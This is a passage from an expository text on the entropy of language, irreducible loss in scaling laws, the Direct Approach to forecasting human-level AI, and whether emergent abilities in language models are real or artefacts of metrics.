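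Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, treats it as an open question whether the entropy rate of language is above zero at all. The total entropy of a stretch of m characters is

H(m) = h·m + G(m)

where h is the entropy rate and G(m) is a part that grows more slowly than m. Over the lengths that researchers can observe, G(m) may dominate. Tanaka-Ishii studied how sequences of characters repeat in whole novels, one of them 586,533 characters long, and left the term h·m out of the fitted formula because the data could not reliably separate it from G(m). In that novel, a power of the logarithm of m described the growth better than a power of m did. The analysis used measures of entropy that give extra weight to frequent sequences, so it doesn't settle the question for Shannon's measure.

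### Entropy rate, limited context and the constant E

When people say that scaling laws reveal "the entropy of language", they may mean any of three quantities.

| Quantity | What it is | How researchers estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy rate | Average unpredictability given unlimited preceding text | By extrapolating from limited contexts |
| Entropy at limited context | Average unpredictability given N preceding characters | From above, by the loss of any model on new text |
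| Irreducible loss, E | Constant in a formula fitted to the losses of many models | By extrapolating to unlimited parameters and data |

The entropy at a limited context is at least as high as the entropy rate, and if Hilberg was right, it is higher at every context length. During training, a model predicts every token in its context window, so it has almost no context for the first few tokens and a full window for the last. If the scaling law were exactly right and an unlimited model with unlimited data predicted perfectly, E would be the average entropy over all positions in the window, which is still above the entropy rate. If the law is only approximately right, E can also fall below the entropy, which a measured loss on new text can do only through chance variation in the sample.

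*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives recent estimates of the irreducible loss. It studies how much similar models disagree, and uses the estimates to calculate what share of the reducible loss this disagreement represents. The next table lists the estimates, converted to bits per byte.

| Text | Context | Lowest measured loss | Fitted floor | Range before the cap |
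|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, web pages selected for educational quality | 512 bytes | 0.638 (Kimi-K2-Base) | 0.593 | none given |
| C4 | up to 1,024 tokens | 0.602 (GLM-4.5-Base) | 0.556 | 0.461–0.613 |
| Web pages from August 2026 | up to 1,024 tokens | 0.481 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base) | 0.458 | 0.375–0.508 |

The figures of 0.593 and 0.638 therefore apply to educational web pages and a context window of roughly a hundred words. They are not the entropy of English or the limit for a model that can read a whole book. With the same window, the fitted floor for C4 is about a fifth higher than for the recent pages, although Ravanbakhsh and colleagues selected and cleaned the recent pages to resemble C4.

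E is a loss per token, so it also depends on the tokenizer. Hoffmann's E of 1.69 nats per token equals 2.44 bits. Scheibner and colleagues found that current tokenizers average four to five characters per token, which makes E about 0.5 to 0.6 bits per character. OLMo 2's tokenizer averages 4.79 characters per token on C4, which gives 0.51 bits per character. Badger and Neligeorge used a tokenizer with a vocabulary of about 8,000, which averages 3.92 bytes per token on web text. With that tokenizer, the same 0.51 bits per character would give an E of 1.38 nats per token.

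DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's 0.481 bits per byte is below all of these conversions of Hoffmann's floor. This doesn't refute Hoffmann's estimate, because the estimate is for a different collection of text. Refuting it would require a loss below the estimate on new text from Hoffmann's collection, with the same tokenizer and context length.

Even for a single set of training runs, E depends on how one fits the formula. The next table compares the published Chinchilla constants with the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, both applied to the Chinchilla model.

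| Nats per token | Published constants | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Penalty for size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Reducible loss | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| Loss | 1.937 | 1.974 |

The refit changes the total loss by only 2% but lowers the reducible part by more than a third, from about 0.25 to about 0.16 nats. Nearly all of this reduction is in the penalty for limited data. Unlimited data would lower this model's loss by 0.16 nats under the published constants, but by less than 0.08 under the refit.

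### Can data identify the floor?

Over the range that researchers have measured, a lower floor with a slower decline can produce nearly the same losses as a higher floor with a faster decline. The next table compares two invented curves, 1.69 + 0.25 × 0.71^k and 1.60 + 0.335 × 0.753^k, where k is the number of tenfold increases in compute from Chinchilla's level.

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Loss with a floor of 1.69 | Loss with a floor of 1.60 |
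|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 2.389 | 2.385 |
| 1/100 | 2.186 | 2.191 |
| 1/10 | 2.042 | 2.045 |
| 1 | 1.940 | 1.935 |
| 1,000 | 1.779 | 1.743 |
| unlimited | 1.690 | 1.600 |

Up to Chinchilla's level, the curves are never more than 0.005 nats apart, although their floors differ by 0.09. Small irregularities between training runs could hide the 0.005-nat gap. Telling the curves apart would require training models with far more compute, and even then a third curve with another floor might fit equally well.

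Ravanbakhsh and colleagues ran into this problem with real models. They fitted a scaling law to 78 measurements of their own small models with the irreducible loss fixed at 0.593 bits per byte, then at 0.638, and then at whatever value fitted best. The typical errors were 0.0193, 0.0200 and 0.0191 bits per byte. When they used the law to predict the loss at a model size they had left out of the fit, the errors were 0.0290, 0.0303 and 0.0304, so fitting the irreducible loss did not improve the predictions. They call uncertainty about its value the most important limitation of their results.

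Checking whether a model's probabilities are accurate doesn't reveal the entropy of language either. A model is calibrated if, for instance, the tokens to which it gives a 70% chance are correct 70% of the time. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that correcting the probabilities of public models lowered their loss by less than 0.34%. But a model that ignored the context and always gave each token its overall frequency in the language would also be calibrated, and its loss would be far above the entropy. Scheibner and colleagues make a similar point about three of their four models. At long contexts, these models' average uncertainty closely matched their actual loss, which would be true of a perfect model but could also be true of an imperfect one.

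The lowest loss that any model achieves on new text is a firm upper bound on the entropy. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used this bound to cut off the top of their ranges. They took web pages from August 2026 so that the models were unlikely to have seen the text already, though some of these pages may still contain older passages. Better models will lower the bound. No measured loss can provide a lower bound, because a high loss may always be due to the model rather than the text.

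Even if the fitted formula has the right shape, the floor for the pages from August 2026 could therefore lie anywhere from 0.375 to 0.481 bits per byte. The reducible share of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss would be 22% with a floor at the low end of this range, 5% with the best-fitting floor, and zero with a floor at the high end.

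## What the distance to the entropy floor says about ability

Even if researchers knew exactly how much of a model's loss is reducible, they would still have to work out from that number what the model can do. The most developed proposal is Barnett and Besiroglu's Direct Approach, which was designed to forecast when AI will match human experts. They assume that a model is at least as competent as an expert if nobody can tell its writing from the expert's. They measure this with the detection test from the discussion of diminishing returns, in which the reducible loss determines how much text an ideal judge needs to tell them apart.

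### The judge's test, step by step

A coin toss decides whether the judge, who knows both sets of probabilities, reads text by a human or by the model.

1. The judge starts with even odds.
2. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds on a human by the human's probability for that token divided by the model's.
3. The judge stops once the odds reach 9 to 1 in either direction, which is 90% confidence.

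In the tea example, 80% of human writers continue with "cold" and the model gives it 50%, so "cold" multiplies the odds that the writer is human by 1.6. Humans choose "off" and "missing" 10% of the time each and the model gives each 25%, so either word multiplies the odds by 0.4. Suppose a human is writing a text in which every token is a choice like this, and the judge starts at even odds. Two likely words followed by an unlikely one leave the odds almost unchanged. If the next five words are all likely ones, the odds rise to 10.7 to 1, and the judge correctly names the human after eight tokens.

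To find the average length of the test, take logarithms, so that the judge adds instead of multiplying. The stopping points are then ln 9, or 2.20 nats, above and below zero. When a human is writing, the judge stops at the right point about 90% of the time and at the wrong one 10% of the time, so the total at the end averages 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats. Each token contributes the divergence on average, which gives

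expected number of tokens ≈ 1.76 / divergence

With the published constants, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.25 nats and the judge needs about 7 tokens. After a tenfold increase in compute it is 0.17 nats and the judge needs 10. (The 19 and 26 tokens given earlier are for a judge who waits for odds of 100 to 1.)

The formula does not account for the possibility that a single surprising token can move the odds well past the stopping point. It also relies on a theorem about long texts, where the evidence per token settles to its average. Seven tokens is a short text, so the formula is better for comparing models than for predicting when a real test would end.

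A larger problem is that the loss does not measure the evidence per token when the model is the writer. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, derives the same formula and points out that this evidence is a different divergence, with the human's and the model's probabilities swapped. In the tea example it is 0.22 nats instead of 0.19. Liu assumes that the two divergences are about equal for a good model.

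That assumption is doubtful for long texts. When researchers measure loss, the model predicts each token from the human-written text before it. When the model writes, it continues from its own output, including its mistakes. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had models of up to about 70 billion parameters continue the openings of Wikipedia passages, stories and programming solutions. They compared each model's uncertainty while writing with its loss on the human originals. Further into the text, the loss stayed level or fell slightly, but the uncertainty kept growing. They suggest that a model occasionally produces a rare token it has hardly seen in training, which makes the text that follows go wrong.

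For prose, the gap between uncertainty and loss shrank only slowly in larger models, roughly as scale to the power −0.05 to −0.1, compared with about −0.3 for code. At −0.1, cutting the gap to a tenth would take ten billion times the data. A judge who reads a long text by a model therefore probably finds more evidence against the model than its loss suggests, and lower loss probably helps the model less than the formula predicts.

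### From an ideal judge to a scientific paper

Human judges don't know the probabilities and overlook most of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for this with a slowdown factor, which is how many times more text a person needs than the ideal judge. They had no measurement of it. Epoch AI later polled its own staff and got a median of 53, with a 15% probability that the factor is below 10 and a 15% probability that it is above 290. Epoch AI described the factor as perhaps the most subjective number in the forecast.

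Liu estimated how much slower people are than an ideal judge at telling a person from a bot, using a 2023 online game in which players chatted for two minutes and then guessed which their partner was. Players were right 60 to 70% of the time after reading 30 to 50 tokens by Liu's count, so they gained between 0.01 and 0.03 nats of evidence per token. According to the Chinchilla law, an ideal judge facing GPT-4 should gain 0.14 nats per token, which makes people 5 to 14 times slower. This estimate is rough because the game used bots from several companies and GPT-4's loss on such text is a guess.

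| | Reducible loss (nats) | Tokens, ideal judge | Tokens, slowdown of 53 | Tokens, slowdown of 5 to 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, published constants | 0.25 | 7 | 380 | 36–100 |
| Ten times the compute, published constants | 0.17 | 10 | 530 | 50–140 |
| Chinchilla, refitted constants | 0.16 | 11 | 600 | 56–160 |

The choice of fit changes the result as much as a tenfold increase in compute does. The slowdown factor matters more than either.

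Barnett and Besiroglu turn tokens into ability by choosing a task and asking how long the model would have to pass as human. In their chess example, if a grandmaster needs 250 moves to recognize a program, the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster or better, because nearly all games are shorter than that. For scientific research, the natural length is that of a paper, which Epoch AI puts at about 5,600 tokens.

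With a slowdown factor of 53, a model could pass for that long once its reducible loss fell to 0.017 nats, about a fifteenth of Chinchilla's. Reaching that loss takes nearly 80 million times Chinchilla's compute under the published constants and about 290,000 times under the refitted ones. The research group Convergence Analysis found a similar gap when it ran a version of the full forecast, which covers a range of text lengths and slowdown factors, with both sets of constants. In its *Now THIS is forecasting*, the refit lowers the median compute requirement from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP.

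An experiment could at least measure the slowdown factor. Barnett and Besiroglu propose revealing a text to volunteers word by word, paying them to name its author as soon as they are 90% sure, and comparing their speed with the ideal judge's. Liu objects that nobody can calculate the ideal judge's odds, because the true probability of a phrase that appears in no collection of text is unknown. He suggests having people tell two language models apart instead, since both models' probabilities are known.

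### Objections to the Direct Approach

Critics objected to Barnett that E need not be the entropy of text, because it is only the loss that a particular model design would reach in the limit with a particular training method and dataset. He agreed, but argued that E should match the entropy if the models are flexible enough. He conceded that a limited context window probably prevents an exact match.

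Even a small gap between E and the true entropy would make the forecast wrong. Suppose the true entropy is 0.09 nats below E, the difference between the two nearly identical curves in the discussion of the floor. Even with unlimited compute, a model would still diverge from human text by 0.09 nats per token. The ideal judge would recognize it after about 20 tokens, and a human with a slowdown factor of 53 would after about 1,000, so the model could never pass as human for the length of a paper.

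Hoffmann's group fitted the law to web text, not scientific papers. A model's average loss on web pages could keep falling because it gets better at predicting recipes and football reports, without getting better at science. Convergence Analysis lists this mismatch among the open questions about the method, and Epoch AI calls its own parameter values highly speculative partly because of it.

Critics also pointed out that important papers go beyond earlier work, so the method may measure only how well a model can rehash what has already been written. Barnett replied that he wants to estimate how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long texts, and that models could already write original poems. The poems are weak evidence because a poem doesn't have to be true, while a judge can recognize a false discovery only by checking it. An ideal judge would catch any difference that matters,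 but the human judge in the calculation needs 53 times as many tokens to do so. The ideal judge would detect a model after about 105 tokens if it can pass with the human judge for 5,600. Calling that model competent assumes that the differences the human missed are harmless.

Most tasks don't require a perfect imitation of experts. Barnett and Besiroglu stress that a model indistinguishable from a human expert must be competent, but that it doesn't have to be indistinguishable to be competent. A program can be excellent at Go, for example, while playing quite unlike a human. They therefore present the compute needed for indistinguishability as an upper bound on the compute needed for competence. Liu calculates that reaching this bound by scaling up a GPT model would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output, and concludes that the first artificial general intelligence will almost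 certainly not be built this way.

The divergence counts every kind of difference between a model's text and human text. A model that uses commas slightly too often can be as easy to detect as one that sometimes draws invalid conclusions. So the method measures how close a model is to human text overall, but it doesn't show which abilities the model lacks.

### People predict tokens worse than small models

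Language models passed people at predicting text long ago, as *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found in two experiments on web text. This undercuts a simpler way to read loss as ability, which is to measure how well people predict text and wait for models to catch up. Barnett himself made a forecast of this kind in 2021.

In the first experiment, 60 people read passages and guessed the next token, seeing the right answer after each guess. They were right 29% of the time over 18,530 guesses, against 56% for GPT-3. A model with only 125 million parameters did better than every participant. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored only 26 to 32%. Some of the gap came from rare names or the unfamiliar way models split text. It narrowed considerably when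 Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words.

Models are trained to assign probabilities to possible next tokens, not just to guess the most likely one, so the second experiment estimated people's perplexity. Because nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, 54 participants instead saw a passage with two possible next tokens, one from the original and one from the small version of GPT-2, and stated how likely each was to be the real one. From these comparisons, Shlegeris and colleagues calculated the probability people assigned to the real token, and found that people did worse than small GPT-2. This evidence is weaker because there were only 120 passages, participants had to choose from 11 fixed probabilities, and some found the scoring confusing. Participants probably did poorly partly because they had trouble stating probabilities.

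Before these experiments, a widely cited comparison gave humans a perplexity of 12 and GPT-3 one of 20.5. The human figure came from a study in which people rated how human a sentence sounded. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings and perplexities of older, weaker models, then extended it far beyond the data to estimate human perplexity. Shlegeris and colleagues reject the figure because of this extrapolation.

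If small GPT-2 already predicts web text better than people do, then reaching "human-level loss" doesn't mean a model has human-level ability. People still write far more coherent text than GPT-2 small does. One possible reason, given in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), is that models store more general knowledge than people and can predict better while still planning poorly. Barnett's method avoids the problem because it compares the model's text with human text and doesn't depend on how well people predict.

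Predicting text can be much harder than writing it. A person needs only one good continuation to write coherently, but a model that predicts well must give a suitable probability to every continuation that any writer might choose. Shlegeris and colleagues note that this can take more knowledge than a person can remember.

Predicting text sometimes takes more skill than writing it. A writer can pick the primes 83 and 97, multiply them, and write "8,051 = 83 × 97". A reader who has seen only "8,051 =" has to factor the number to predict the rest. Similarly, a chemist reports a result after doing the experiment, but a model needs to know some chemistry to predict it. Predicting human text perfectly would therefore require abilities that the people who wrote it lack.

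### Does the floor imply a ceiling?

Badger and Neligeorge use the entropy of language to study how good a language model can possibly be. They don't make the following argument, which is a tempting answer to that question.

1. Loss cannot fall below the entropy of the text.
2. The best models are already close to it.
3. Ability depends on loss.
4. So ability is close to its maximum.

The first premise is true of the average loss on new text of a given kind, with a given amount of context. But the limit applies to guessing what people wrote, and much of that uncertainty has nothing to do with ability. A model that cannot predict whether someone wrote that the tea had gone "cold" or "off" lacks a fact about that cup of tea. It can still solve an equation, where the answer has no entropy once the problem is known. The limit also changes with the amount of context, since the loss that Scheibner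 and colleagues measured on web pages kept falling as they gave models more of it.

Data that looks random can also have hidden structure. Liu gives the example of the digits of π starting from a very distant position. They look completely random to anyone who doesn't recognize them, although a simple rule determines every one. Similarly, a system of a different design could predict some of what a fitted law counts as irreducible.

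The entropy floor is uncertain, so it is unclear how close models are to it. Estimates of the reducible share of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss range from 0 to 22%. Even if models are close to the floor, much may be left to gain, as The Direct Approach shows. If Chinchilla's reducible loss fell from 0.25 to 0.025 nats, its total loss would fall by 11%, but the ideal judge would need 70 tokens instead of 7 to recognize its text. Another tenfold cut would lower the total loss by just over 1% and raise the number of tokens to 700. That number grows without limit as the loss approaches the floor.

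The third premise is only partly true. Models of the same kind usually become more able as their loss falls, but other things affect ability too. Cao and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions made their writing less uncertain and raised their loss on human text. The trained models produce long, coherent answers, but by the argument's measure they are further from the floor than the versions they started from. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task instead of matching a text, can also improve ability without lowering loss.

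Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion depends on a fourth, that a small further reduction in loss can bring only a small gain in ability.

### The last fractions of a bit

The writer Gwern Branwen argues almost the opposite in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay written after the release of GPT-3 in 2020. He argues that the final bits of loss are the most valuable to remove. A model first learns the frequencies of letters, then spelling, then which words go together, and each of these lowers the loss a lot because it helps predict almost every word. The remaining loss comes from rare cases that require logic, common sense or an understanding of people.

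He illustrates this with pronouns. Any reader would notice if a sentence about Janelle eating ice cream continued with "he". But choosing between "he" and "she" at random would add only one bit to a model's loss on that word, or less than 0.02 bits per character averaged over the whole sentence. Other errors, such as forgetting that a character died ten sentences earlier, add even less.

Under the Chinchilla law, a tenfold increase in compute from Chinchilla's level lowers loss by 0.07 nats per token, or about 0.02 bits per character, which is roughly the saving from getting the pronoun right in such a sentence. Chinchilla's entire reducible loss under the published constants is about 0.08 bits per character. An ability that saves one bit every 5,000 characters, or about every two pages, accounts for 0.0002 bits per character, so even this small remainder has room for about 400 such abilities.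 A great deal of ability could therefore fit into the reducible loss, although this arithmetic doesn't show that it is there.

Branwen cited GPT-3 as evidence. It could learn new tasks from a few examples, which GPT-2 mostly could not, after what he described as a halving of the loss. But he compared figures in different units, 3.3 bits for GPT-2 and 1.73 nats for GPT-3. GPT-2's loss is 2.3 nats, so the loss fell by only a quarter. If anything, the correction strengthens his case, because the same gain in ability came from a smaller improvement in prediction.

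His benchmark for human performance, about 0.7 bits per character, has held up less well. He asked how anyone could deny that a model below that level truly understands. Two years later, Chinchilla reached 0.667 bits per byte on web pages and still got about a third of the MMLU exam questions wrong. The human experiments used different text, but no version of the benchmark seems to mark the point where a model starts to understand.

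The idea that what remains to be learned is rare has some support. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) argues that loss follows a power law because natural data contains ever rarer features, which models learn as they grow. This is an intuitive theory, not an experiment. Scheibner and colleagues did observe that predictions based on distant context improve late in training, and following a plot or an argument requires such context.

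But some rare features involve no reasoning, such as the names of minor officials, the wording of standard contracts and the habits of particular websites. Knowledge like this probably contributed to the models' lead over people in the guessing game. Branwen acknowledged, as a possible problem for his own argument, that a model might keep absorbing facts and surface patterns without ever reaching the harder abilities. The results on instruction training also count against the strong claim that long-range coherence comes only with the last bits of loss, since this training can improve coherence while raising the loss.

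A better test would compare a smaller and a larger model token by token on new text. Researchers could then sort the tokens on which the larger model improved most by whether predicting them takes a fact, a turn of phrase, or an inference from earlier in the passage. If inferences made up a growing share of the gains as models approached the floor, Branwen would be right about where the value lies. In the extreme case, the most important abilities could change the average loss by less than it varies randomly between samples of text. Researchers would then have to test for those abilities with tasks that need them, because measuring average loss would not reveal them.

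## How a fall in loss turns into higher task scores

Suppose the answer to a test question is ten tokens long and a model earns the point only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its score on such questions is p¹⁰.

| Probability of getting each token right | Loss per answer token (nats) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 11% |
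| 0.90 | 0.105 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 90% |

The loss on each token is −ln p, and the score is e raised to the power of minus the ten tokens' total loss. From the first row to the last, the model becomes about a quarter more likely to get each token right, but its score rises more than eightfold.

Suppose the loss on answer tokens starts at 0.8 nats (an invented figure) and halves with each hundredfold increase in compute, as the reducible loss does under the Chinchilla law.

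| Compute | Loss per answer token (nats) | Wrong tokens per answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 100 million | 0.05 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 10 billion | 0.025 | 0.2 | 78% |

The number of wrong tokens falls from the start, but the score hardly moves at first. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly get nothing right and the next one would get about two, so a chart of scores would show a flat line and then a climb. The climb is steepest at a score of 37%, or 1/e, where the total loss on an answer is 1 nat. With answers of 20 tokens, each score in the table would take another hundredfold increase in compute. (The same arithmetic applies to chains of many steps, which have a section of their own.)

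Real mistakes tend to cluster in the hard questions, which raises the score. A model that gets every token right in 80% of questions and every token wrong in the rest also has an average p of 0.80, but it scores 80% instead of 11%.

### The dispute over emergence

By 2022, researchers had seen many sudden gains in real models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the score jumped at 2 × 10^22 FLOP. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jump came at about 10^23 FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing,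 while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

A flat score on a task can wrongly suggest that more scale won't help. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected the network's design or training method. Chinchilla also failed. PaLM, a Google model with a similar design and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, scored well above chance, so greater scale was enough to raise the score.

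Wei and colleagues knew that the scoring could partly explain sudden jumps in task scores. A test that demands an exact match gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, so a model can improve without its score changing. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell even in small models whose scores were near chance. They still considered this explanation incomplete, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where a model only has to pick a label.

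Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric, together with too few test questions and too few large models, could fully explain sudden jumps in task scores. They had four sizes of GPT-3, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted only exact answers, scores on answers of four or five digits rose abruptly with model size. The improvement was smooth when they scored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct. With many more test questions, they found that even the smallest model gave exact answers more often than chance. Exact scores fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as predicted by the formula p^L, where p is the probability of getting each token right and L is the number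 of tokens.

Schaeffer and colleagues then examined published results. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed a jump, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice grading, accounted for more than 92% of the hand-labelled cases. Multiple-choice grading gives a full point if the model gives the correct option the highest probability, and nothing otherwise. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities the model gives to the options.

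The arithmetic experiments are strong evidence that someone with the right measure could have predicted many of these gains. The gains were still real for users. Most people have no use for a sum with one wrong digit, so exact match measures what they want, and by that measure the models went from nearly useless to useful.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argued against the metric explanation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of the same English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 tasks about every 43 billion tokens. When they plotted scores against loss instead of size, all three models fell on the same curve, as did 28 smaller models trained on varying amounts of data.

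On eight of the tasks, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then began to rise. These four tasks were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Du and colleagues proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Because the scaling law relates loss to model size, a threshold in loss also implies a threshold in size, which would explain why abilities seemed to emerge as models grew. The value of 2.2 applies only to models with this tokenizer and training text.

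Du and colleagues checked the threshold on MMLU and C-Eval with two smoother measures. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat above a loss of 2.2. The Brier score improved there, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving each of four options 25%. A model that is always certain of a randomly chosen option has an average Brier score of 1.5, so it could halve its score by learning to give every option 25%, without knowing any of the answers. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement may have come from this.

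They did not run the same check on GSM8K, where a model writes out several steps and gets credit only for the final answer. The threshold there could still be an effect of the scoring.

### Jumps that depend on chance

Developers usually train one large model of each size, so a chart of scores has one point per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when one trains the same model many times with different random seeds, which determine the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training data.

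Researchers trained small Transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, with few in between. Some models had learned a method that works for longer numbers, and others had not. The successful cluster appeared abruptly once the networks had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads (the parts that relate tokens to each other) per layer. The share of successful runs then rose gradually with size, but the most common score jumped only at a larger size.

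Suppose that 10% of runs succeed at one model size, 40% at the next and 80% at the one after that. With one run per size, the most likely result is two failures followed by a success, which looks like a sudden jump even though the chance of success rose steadily. With another seed, the same sizes can produce a smooth curve.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer. In a more realistic test, they replaced parts of the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small public model, with random values and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero because they didn't give valid answers. At 10%, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs were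 in or close to the upper group. Runs of a version three times as large were consistently in or close to that group with just 10% MMLU questions. The loss on the answers also formed two clusters.

Much of what the models in these runs learned or failed to learn was the format of a multiple-choice test, which is a modest ability. Nobody has repeated a large model's full training often enough to see whether it behaves the same way. But the result weakens both sides' accounts, because some jumps remain under a smoother metric, and the size at which scores jump in a single series of models may be far above the minimum size needed for the ability.

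Other work points to real thresholds in small networks. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a Transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers, which depends on the task's difficulty. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly together.

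A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps in scores but not others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a more recent overview, still describes it as contested whether abilities emerge suddenly. The choice of metric explains many published cases, especially those with long exact answers, but the results on MMLU are hard to explain that way.

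### Forecasting scores from loss

A developer who wants to know how a planned model will score can forecast it in two steps. A scaling law fitted to smaller models gives the loss at the planned compute. A second curve, fitted to those models' losses and scores, turns the loss into a score. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, describe the usual choice for the second curve, a logistic function. In slightly different notation, it is

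score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

where L is the loss, b is the score for guessing, and b + a is the highest score the curve can reach. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and k sets how steep the curve is there.

A small error in predicted loss can become a larger error in predicted score. The published Chinchilla constants predict a loss of 1.937 nats for Chinchilla, and the refitted constants predict 1.974 nats, about 2% higher. On an invented test with b = 25%, a = 70%, L₀ = 1.90 nats and k = 20, the curve converts these losses to scores of 48% and 38%, a difference of ten points.

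The second step, predicting scores from loss, adds its own errors. Hu and colleagues gave logistic curves the true loss of each model, which removed any error from the first step. The predicted scores were still off by 3.56 points on average over 66 tasks. The errors were around four times as large for models from unfamiliar families as for new runs of familiar ones.

*Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre et al., 2024) uses a simpler curve, a·e^(cL) + b. Because perplexity is e^L, this makes the score a linear function of a power of the perplexity. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) makes a related claim, that a model's intelligence is a linear function of how well it compresses text. If ability were a linear function of something so easy to measure, developers could forecast it from a few small models.

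Gadre's group fitted its curve to the average error over many tasks, where irregularities in single tasks can cancel out. Lourie and colleagues examined the group's 46 tasks one by one and found that 18, or 39%, were predictable. As loss fell, some scores on the other 28 tasks rose and then dropped, some fluctuated wildly or showed no trend, some stayed flat and then jumped, and some got worse.

Researchers call this last pattern inverse scaling (McKenzie et al., 2023). It can happen because a model with a low loss is good at predicting what people write, and people write many false things. If most web pages repeat a popular misconception, a model that predicts them better will give the misconception a higher probability. Chance can also produce a decline. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, on a counting task, the average score fell over certain ranges of model size because fewer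 runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept getting better.

The relationship between loss and task scores also depends on how the experiment is set up. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Gadre's group found that scores went up and down as loss fell, while another group found a clean curve. The two groups had formatted the test differently, and Gadre's group had used fewer answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the other group's models showed no trend. Lourie and colleagues think this is because the models' losses were too similar, since a trend did appear among Gadre's models, which covered a wider range. Some of the 28 failures might also disappear with better experiments, and Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice.

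The choice of text for measuring loss reversed the comparison on CoQA but had a milder effect on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a description. When loss was measured on C4, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama, another large text collection, followed the same curve. When it was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed far better than their loss would suggest.

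### Models with the same loss and the same training data

Most of these reversals come from comparing models with different training data. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's loss on one text relates to its loss on another, including the text of test tasks. They found that the training data determine this relationship. Model size, training settings, the tokenizer and even large differences in network design, such as between Mamba and the Transformer, had little effect.

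These results relate one loss to another, not to a task score. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, draw from them the stronger conclusion that models trained on the same data and with the same perplexity have the same capabilities, even if nobody can predict what those will be. They call this the perplexity-capability correspondence and assume it in their own work, where they choose between network designs by comparing the losses of models with 4 to 268 million parameters.

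The correspondence between loss and task scores can hold even on tasks where forecasts fail. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, models of different sizes had about the same MMLU score at the same loss, but nobody could have predicted the rise in scores below 2.2 nats from models with a higher loss. A developer could therefore use loss to compare two designs without knowing what either will be able to do at a larger scale.

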